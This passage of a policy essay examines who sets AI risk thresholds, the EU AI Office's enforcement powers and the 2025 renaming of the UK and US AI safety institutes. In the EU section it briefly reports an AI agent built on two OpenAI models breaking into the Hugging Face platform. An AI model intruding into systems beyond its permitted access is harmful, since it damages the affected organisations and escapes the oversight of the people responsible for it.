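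Sheila Jasanoff doubted that anyone can simply find the border Weinberg had in mind. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientists who advised American regulators on subjects such as pesticides and food additives, she found that advisers and officials negotiated where science stopped and policy began. Whatever they placed on the scientific side became harder to challenge. DSIT drew such a border when it said that its institute would evaluate models but never call one "safe". That promise was useful, but it left every choice within the evaluation, including the choice of harms and baseline, on the technical side.

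Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who act on it can apply their own values. A doctor deciding whether to give a batch of polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different degrees of certainty that it is safe, so no single verdict on the batch could serve them both, though both can use the same probability.

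Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5% and not 3% or 10%. Jeffrey could answer that a scientist has a degree of belief and need not accept any statement about it. That answer works better for one person placing a bet than for a government institute, whose staff have to agree on a figure and sign it.

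Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defends a more practical version of the ideal, in which scientists who are unsure can weaken their claims until no reasonable person would dispute them, for instance by giving a range or listing what they do not know. The UK AISI did something like this when it stated that it had disabled the safeguards and that its results did not reflect public use. OpenAI, its critics and a minister can all accept the claim that "this model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs under these conditions".

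But a claim can become too weak to use. If the testers would say only that the probability of danger lies between 0.1% and 30%, the range would include both the 1% and the 10% lines, and neither minister in the example would know what to do. A narrower range would help them more, but the testers would have to risk being wrong. Careful wording also doesn't remove the choices made before the test, such as the choice to test for hacking but not manipulation.

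Betz's advice is still worth following, because it removes the value judgements that are easiest to remove and lets readers see some of the others. However, the defence assumes that a politician will weigh M and F. In Britain no minister has a general power to stop a release, so even if the institute leaves M and F entirely to others, the head of the company is the one who weighs them.

### Who should set the line?

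Many recent writers on AI risk say that companies should not set risk thresholds alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators need to be involved because people's tolerance for risk varies between countries and kinds of institution. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. But a third party may be an auditor or a standards committee, and voters have no more control over those than over OpenAI. The survey also recorded the views of experts rather than the public.

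Developers do not always consult anyone else about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for consulting the public or regulators on this question, and 0% for explaining any departure from the levels of risk that other industries tolerate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers thresholds based on test results promising but hard to apply, and advises against relying only on the amount of computing used in training, the measure in EU law. It suggests that companies' own frameworks might lead to an industry consensus. That would be convenient, but the companies bear most of F and only part of M.

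In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort the unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists lack a consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it. A dispute about how many deaths would justify holding back a useful product does not fit easily into any of these. Ziosi and colleagues do acknowledge that some of their "problems" are lasting disagreements, and that risk planning includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

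Public bodies in other industries have stated openly how much risk they will accept. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published figures for tolerable risk. Its later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), puts the limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Officials set these figures, but anyone can read them and object. Doing the same for AI would be difficult because engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, while nobody has comparable data on models that are a few weeks old.

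In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. Better testing would give everyone a more reliable p, but somebody would still have to choose F and M. Elected politicians can do part of this, as California's legislature did when it wrote 50 deaths and $1 billion into law. The legislature did not specify how probable such a disaster must be before a company has to hold a model back.

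## Who decides at the EU AI Office, and who can overrule it?

The European Union has taken powers over frontier models that Britain and the United States did not initially give their institutes. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, fine its developer and require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its most important decisions belong to the commissioners, one from each member state, who also handle trade and industrial policy.

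### An office inside the Commission

The AI Act defines the Office as the Commission's "function" of implementing and supervising the rules on AI, and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission (definition reproduced in *Article 92*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Office has no legal personality, governing board or budget of its own. Its head reports, through more senior officials, to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

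The Office is well protected from national governments but not from the EU's own commissioners. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, so a French minister who wanted gentle treatment for the French developer Mistral could lobby the Commission but could not give it an order. The commissioners, however, can overrule the Office's staff, move them or change their priorities. In the language of agents and trustees, the Commission is close to being a trustee, and the Office is a team that works for it.

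This matters when a decision about a model affects the Commission's other work. In July 2026, after the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most leading developers are American, so commissioners considering a fine for one of them know that the US may respond with tariffs on European cars, even though tariffs have no bearing on whether the company broke the AI Act.

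### From the computing threshold to a fine

The Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could do serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51* (European Commission online edition), the law presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed it.

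Nothing in particular happens to a model when it reaches the EU threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a general reporting threshold ten times higher. Choosing either figure involves a value judgement about how many harmless models to burden in order to catch a harmful one.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear of a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this, and the Commission decides whether it has. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. Without this power, the rules could miss a small model trained to imitate a much larger one.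 After designation, a developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and it must give new reasons.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. European Union rules require at least a simple majority of the panel to support an alert. But the Commission selects the panel's members, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission also doesn't have to act on an alert, because under the European Commission's *Article 90* it "may" use its powers.

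The Commission usually begins an investigation by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it require a developer to supply technical records and any other information needed to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. This power is the largest practical difference from the UK AISI, which relies on developers' agreement to test unreleased models.

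The most intrusive power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that ignore a request for information, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum for all these offences.

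A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. If the Commission does nothing, the developer's decision stands.

| Step | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Change the computing threshold | Commission | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| Designate a model | Commission | The scientific panel can prompt it; the EU courts can annul it |
| Demand information | Commission | The scientific panel can ask for a demand |
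| Evaluate a model | AI Office, for the Commission | The Office must first consult the AI Board of member states |
| Require safeguards or withdrawal | Commission | The Office informs the Board; the courts can annul the decision |
| Impose a fine | Commission | The developer can reply first; the courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

### What Parliament, governments and judges can do

Elected politicians have the most control over the general rules. The Commission can change the threshold only through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that lets it amend details of a statute. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either body stops the change. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs a qualified majority,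 which here means 72% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. At any time, either body can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

That veto does not cover decisions about individual models. If the Commission declined to designate a powerful new model, or accepted weak promises from its developer, Parliament could not substitute its own decision. It could summon commissioners to a hearing, put written questions, cut the budget or dismiss the whole Commission. Dismissal takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. A motion of censure in July 2025, unrelated to AI, failed by 360 votes to 175. Members are unlikely to dismiss the Commission over one AI model, so the threat gives them little influence over the Office's daily work.

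National governments have a say in detailed procedures, such as how the Commission selects outside evaluators. The Commission sets these in implementing acts, which a committee of member-state officials votes on. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the Commission has consulted on a draft covering evaluations and fines. Parliament can complain that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, but cannot veto it. On individual cases, governments speak through the AI Board, which has one representative per country and can only advise.

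The courts can overrule the Commission directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the passage of the Act that subjects all the Commission's decisions under it to review by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own. On complex technical matters, they normally check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right and avoided obvious errors of judgement. They would probably not decide for themselves how much cyber risk Europeans should tolerate.

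Judicial review also makes it easier to overrule the Commission when it does too much than when it does too little. A company that the Commission orders to withdraw a model can sue. A hospital or a citizen who thinks the Commission too lenient usually can't, because they must show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. Parliament and member states can sue the Commission for failing to act, but a law that says it "may" act gives them little to enforce. Firms that build products on somebody else's model can complain through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but a complaint doesn't entitle them to a particular result.

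### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties for general-purpose models under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, taking effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027 or August 2028. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

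The Omnibus also moved work from national authorities to Brussels. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for courts, banks and the police. Although its political superiors control it, the Office has the powers of a strong regulator over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A national judge who authorises a search may check whether it is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it fails to comply.

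The Commission used its new powers over models quickly but cautiously. On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be true. The article on models does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it obliges developers to reply.

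As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine, withdrawal or compulsory evaluation involving a general-purpose model. That is unsurprising after four months. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

The AI Office prefers persuasion to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue may well make a model safer sooner than a lawsuit would, but it takes place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office won a real concession or made one. The Omnibus requires the Office to publish its decisions on binding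 commitments and penalties for AI systems, but the articles on models contain no such requirement.

Some politicians grew impatient after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and he urged the Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news service). Researchers and campaign groups had already written to the Commission's president asking for firm enforcement. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

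The Office may not have enough staff to be much firmer. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus requires the Office to have "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual negotiation between Parliament and governments. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in checking that AI-enabled systems behave safely.

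### Who wrote the code of practice?

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, and the way the code was produced is the closest thing in Europe to the depoliticization that critics describe.

The Office began drafting the code of practice in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. It chose thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. The experts published three drafts and, on 10 July 2025, a final text with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

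The hardest political question was which risks every developer of a powerful model would have to examine. The first draft counted large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law. They were objecting to who was making the decision as well as to the treatment of discrimination. Parliament and the Council had written of "negative effects" on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and the drafters were now ranking those effects.

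The final code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For other dangers, including those to fundamental rights, a company must consider a list of possible risks and decide which are systemic risks posed by its model. This is stricter than the third draft but still leaves much to the company's judgment. The code also lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the Office. The company therefore makes the first judgment about risk, and a European public official can challenge it.

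Critics disagreed about who had captured the process. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had special workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far less chance to speak. Reporters Without Borders walked out because it thought the drafts neglected the danger to reliable news. Authors' and publishers' organisations found the copyright chapter too weak. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went well beyond the Act. The heads of more than forty European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years.

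Complaints from both sides do not prove that the drafters found the right balance. The developers had a reasonable claim to extra meetings, since they knew most about how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures. But that claim is much stronger on questions such as how to secure a model against theft than on whether discrimination belongs on the compulsory list, where developers have no more authority than anyone else.

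Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter. Signing is optional, but Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

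The Omnibus has since removed one occasion for governments to vote on such a code. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, which would have gone before the committee of member-state officials. Now the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion and publishes the result. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. This is true, but most of the leading developers follow the code, and no elected official has to approve it.

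### The Meroni and ESMA cases

EU law limits how far the Office can be moved away from politicians, which would be the obvious remedy if its place among them is the problem. The limit comes from a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice on a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, left two private-law bodies in Brussels to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the payments it had to make under the scheme, and the Court ruled in its favour.

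Under the Court's Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. With such discretion, the delegate's choices would replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible. The doctrine resembles the democratic objection to delegation, although the Court was concerned with the balance between institutions rather than with voters.

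The Court relaxed the Meroni doctrine in 2014 without abandoning it. After the financial crisis, the EU had allowed one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The British government argued that such a ban involved the kind of discretion that Meroni forbids. The Court held that the power was precise enough because of the limits on it. ESMA could act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability that crossed borders and that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary and came up for review at least every three months.

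The two judgments suggest that an agency could receive some of the Commission's AI powers unchanged and others only in a narrower form. The powers to demand documents and test models look safe to transfer, and the power to temporarily ban a model that exceeds a danger level set in law might be too. The power in Article 93 to have a model withdrawn "where necessary and appropriate" would be much harder to transfer, because the agency would have to decide how much risk to accept for a useful product. To make the transfer lawful, Parliament and the Council would have to write more of that judgement into the statute. The doctrine, which people usually describe as an obstacle to independent agencies, would then force elected politicians to make a decision about risk that the present law lets them avoid.

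### Should the EU have a separate AI agency?

In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final Act left the Office inside the Commission but gave the Commission far more power over general-purpose models than the original proposal did.

The main argument for separating the AI Office from the Commission is that the Commission has conflicting jobs. It promotes European AI, negotiates with Washington and polices the developers, and a commissioner can be lenient in one job to make progress in another without telling anyone. An agency with a single task would have less reason to make such trades. Its director could have a fixed term and would appear before Parliament to answer questions only about AI, whereas members who question Virkkunen have to cover her whole portfolio. Majone's old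 worry that a more political Commission makes less credible promises applies with some force to a promise to withdraw an American company's most popular product from the market.

A new agency, however, would take years to set up. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in 2021, legislators adopted the law in 2024, and the authority will not supervise banks directly until 2028. Frontier models change too fast for Europe to spend that long reorganizing its experts. Separation would not solve the staff shortage either, because EU agencies have much the same pay rules as the Commission. It could also weaken protection from national governments, because member states usually have seats on an agency's board, and the agency's independence would rest on an ordinary law instead of a treaty like the one that guarantees the Commission's.

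There is also a democratic argument for leaving the decision with the Commission. Withdrawing a model that millions of Europeans use for work would be a political act, and Parliament can dismiss the commissioners who order it. Critics can fairly object that this power is too blunt to be much use, but Parliament would find it even harder to remove an agency director with a protected term, because such terms are meant to make removal difficult.

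The EU already has a way to separate expert assessment from the decision. The European Medicines Agency evaluates a new drug and publishes its opinion, and the Commission then grants or refuses permission to sell it. The EU's system for failing banks works similarly. An agency, the Single Resolution Board, draws up the plan, but the plan takes effect only if the Commission endorses its discretionary parts. In 2024, in a case about the collapse of Spain's Banco Popular, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's endorsement was the act that companies could challenge, because the Commission was responsible for the policy choice.

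An AI agency of this kind could test models, judge the evidence and publicly recommend withdrawing a model, and the Commission would have to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal. This arrangement fits the Meroni doctrine and would stop commissioners from hiding a trade concession inside a technical finding. Requiring a second decision would cause delay in an emergency, although a deadline could limit it, as in the rules for failing banks, which give the Commission only 24 hours. The case for moving testing and advice out of the Commission is therefore stronger than the case for moving the final decision. Even moving testing and advice may not be worth the disruption while the Office is still sending out its first letters.

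## What did the renaming of the UK and US institutes in 2025 change?

In 2025, Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and moved away from social questions such as bias, though the British institute kept more of its old work than the announcement suggested. Neither country had defined its institute's work in a statute, so one cabinet member in each could change the name and remit by announcing it, without a vote in Parliament or Congress. The European Union, by contrast, had to amend a law in 2026 to change what its AI Office does.

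### Bias in the first British remit

When Rishi Sunak announced the UK AISI in October 2023, he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as Computer Weekly reported. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT planned tests for psychological harm, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions, and suggested that the institute might also develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

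In its introduction to the summit where the institute opened, the UK government argued that existing international and national processes were the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination.

The institute studied bias anyway. A progress report by the AI Safety Institute (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend careers to invented teenagers. They varied the teenagers' sex and their parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of its answers and a historian in 4%. When the parents were less affluent, the shares were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could plausibly affect people's earnings. They also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes.

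The institute planned to expand this work under Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who led its research on societal impacts. It also invited grant applications on bias in transport and emergency services, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the UK institute. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported.

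The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It promised that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The release announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services.

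Kyle gave slightly different accounts of how much was changing. In the press release, he said that the institute's work "won't change" but also that it would have a "renewed focus". In a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said the department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI is trustworthy). In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had.

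That last claim is hard to reconcile with the career-advice experiment, which the institute had published a year earlier as one of three case studies of its work. The institute had studied bias, though probably never as its main subject.

Kyle gave the most revealing justification in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's staff did not decide what counted as bias because they were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be". In the same speech, he instructed them to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

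Some press coverage overstated the change. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running out of control, but Kyle had listed threats to human control among the institute's subjects and had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

### Reactions to the British change

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the remit. He pointed out that ministers had promised to deal with such harms through the institute, and doubted that they had another plan. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* also quotes his view that the narrower focus was out of step with public expectations. Kyle, by contrast, told Onwurah that the change brought the institute into line with those expectations, but neither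 he nor Birtwistle cited a survey.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact came closest to the academic argument about depoliticization. He warned that if the government stopped examining the data behind AI models, it would leave "those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms" instead of exploring them in the "democratic light of day" (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). On Colin Hay's scale, that would move the decisions from government to private companies.

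Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the armed forces' use of frontier models, since such models can leak sensitive data and have security flaws of their own. But Khlaaf worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems too early. Khlaaf wanted evaluators with no industry partnerships, but the government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

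In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, did not object to the name but thought that "security" suggested an attacker. An AI system could cause a disaster in a power grid or a financial market without anybody misusing it. The group compared looking only at misuse to checking an aircraft's pilot and ignoring the aircraft. Ignoring other risks would have been a serious gap, but the institute continued to study systems that escape human control.

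Others welcomed the change or thought it unimportant. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its founding, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The cybersecurity journalist Dan Raywood saw a chance for government departments to work together. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, agreed with Hogarth about the institute's history but argued that if it had always dealt mainly with extreme risks, renaming it achieved little. Bhatti thought the government should have turned it into a centre for helping people adopt AI.

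### What the British institute did next

After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's research agenda still included a good deal of social science. techUK (2025), a technology trade association, reported in May that the institute was investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate opinion. The institute listed these subjects as "Societal Resilience" and "Human Influence". In July it described a new societal resilience team, whose concerns included chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermined learning in schools. In May 2026 it announced that it would work with Microsoft on societal resilience, among other subjects.

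| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included, as human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Included, as societal resilience |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a named priority | New criminal misuse team |
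| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |

The new vocabulary did change the meaning. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the UK institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and had dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes". Resilience is how well a society copes with a shock, which is a different matter from whether a system discriminates between people. For example, a school might cope very well with an AI careers adviser even if it steered poorer pupils away from diplomacy. However, Rachovitsa goes too far in writing that the institute now focuses only on security risks, since its published agenda is broader.

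The AI Security Institute also grew. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. Summerfield, who once led its work on societal impacts, is now one of its two research directors. Its first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each to work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Ministers were plainly not winding the institute down, though nobody can tell from these figures how much it would have grown under its old name.

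In another reorganisation in July 2026, the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute's website still lists DSIT as its parent department, but its official government page shows the move. The culture department took over responsibility for tackling misinformation, so two of the subjects in Sunak's original promise, extreme risks and misinformation, are now handled by separate departments.

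### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

The new US administration began to change the institute months before renaming it. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "ideological bias" in AI. NIST then told scientists working with the US AISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their list of expected skills, according to Rachovitsa and Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Whitford (2025) noted the tension with NIST's long-guarded reputation for staying out of politics in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*.

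In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the planned cuts did not fit well with the views of Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

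Conservatives had their own suspicions about the institute's work. In March 2025 the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) requested messages between the institute's staff and its partner organisations that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias". Critics may see a government body that discusses misinformation with technology companies as preparing to censor people. Research on these subjects was therefore politically disputed before Lutnick announced the new name.

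In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick made the same complaint, that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised to free innovators from such standards, although the institute had never had the power to impose any. The department credited the decision to Lutnick, acting "under the direction of President Trump".

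The US institute, renamed CAISI, would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the department's examples did not include bias or loss of control. The department also gave CAISI tasks that have little to do with danger, such as assessing international competition in AI. CAISI would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. These are policy goals, and they require a body that tests American models to also protect the models' makers from foreign rules.

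Rachovitsa objects to the word "demonstrable" because a risk remains speculative until somebody studies it. A budget of $10 million a year could justify starting with dangers that can be tested for, but it doesn't explain why bias was dropped. The British researchers had demonstrated bias using invented teenagers and a few prompts, which is far easier than demonstrating that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The administration left bias out because it disagreed with the research politically, and it was fairly open about this in the executive order.

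Carvao (2025) wrote in July that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, expected little effect on international cooperation. He told Yoo (2025) that he thought the word "Center" showed that the Americans meant to be at the centre of that cooperation.

CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued to test models, paying more attention to Chinese ones. But the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests run by the international network of institutes, according to Rachovitsa. In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the name of the institute's consortium, which began with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's new goals were innovation and adoption, though it would continue some of its earlier work and have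 six groups working on measurement and evaluation. CAISI was renamed again that autumn.

### The network drops "safety" too

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with the aim of advancing AI safety, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The United States was its first chair. Its first joint research agenda covered the risks of synthetic content (text, images or sound made by AI), and members and other funders committed more than $11 million to it, according to NIST.

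At a meeting in Canada in July 2025, members discussed a new name but did not approve one because some objected. Kim described the disagreement to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. Rachovitsa attributes the proposal to Britain and the United States and quotes the South Korean director's response to their new policies: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

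The objections did not last. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Yoo (2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*) reported that Britain had led the calls for a new name. The South Korean institute's head now said the change was a response to rapid advances in AI.

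All ten members stayed in the network, and the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Governments can agree on how to run a test even if they disagree about which dangers matter. However, the French member advised evaluators with limited resources to set priorities by first asking which decision a test would inform, and for whom, and that question brings politics back into the choice of tests.

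| Renaming | Who decided | Did a legislature vote? | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, February 2025 | Technology secretary | No | Bias excluded; new crime team; staff grew; most other research continued |
| US AISI, June 2025 | Commerce secretary, directed by the President | No | Narrower list of risks; new tasks in trade and standards; no part in two joint tests |
| International network, December 2025 | Member institutes and governments | No | Britain coordinates; more emphasis on shared testing methods |

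### Did politicians take back control?

The institutes were never at arm's length from politicians. In the UK, Sunak defined the first remit in a speech, and Kyle defined the second, writing "I have therefore instructed the Institute". His authority to do so was clear. Ministers kept control when the government changed, so politicians were not reasserting it in 2025.

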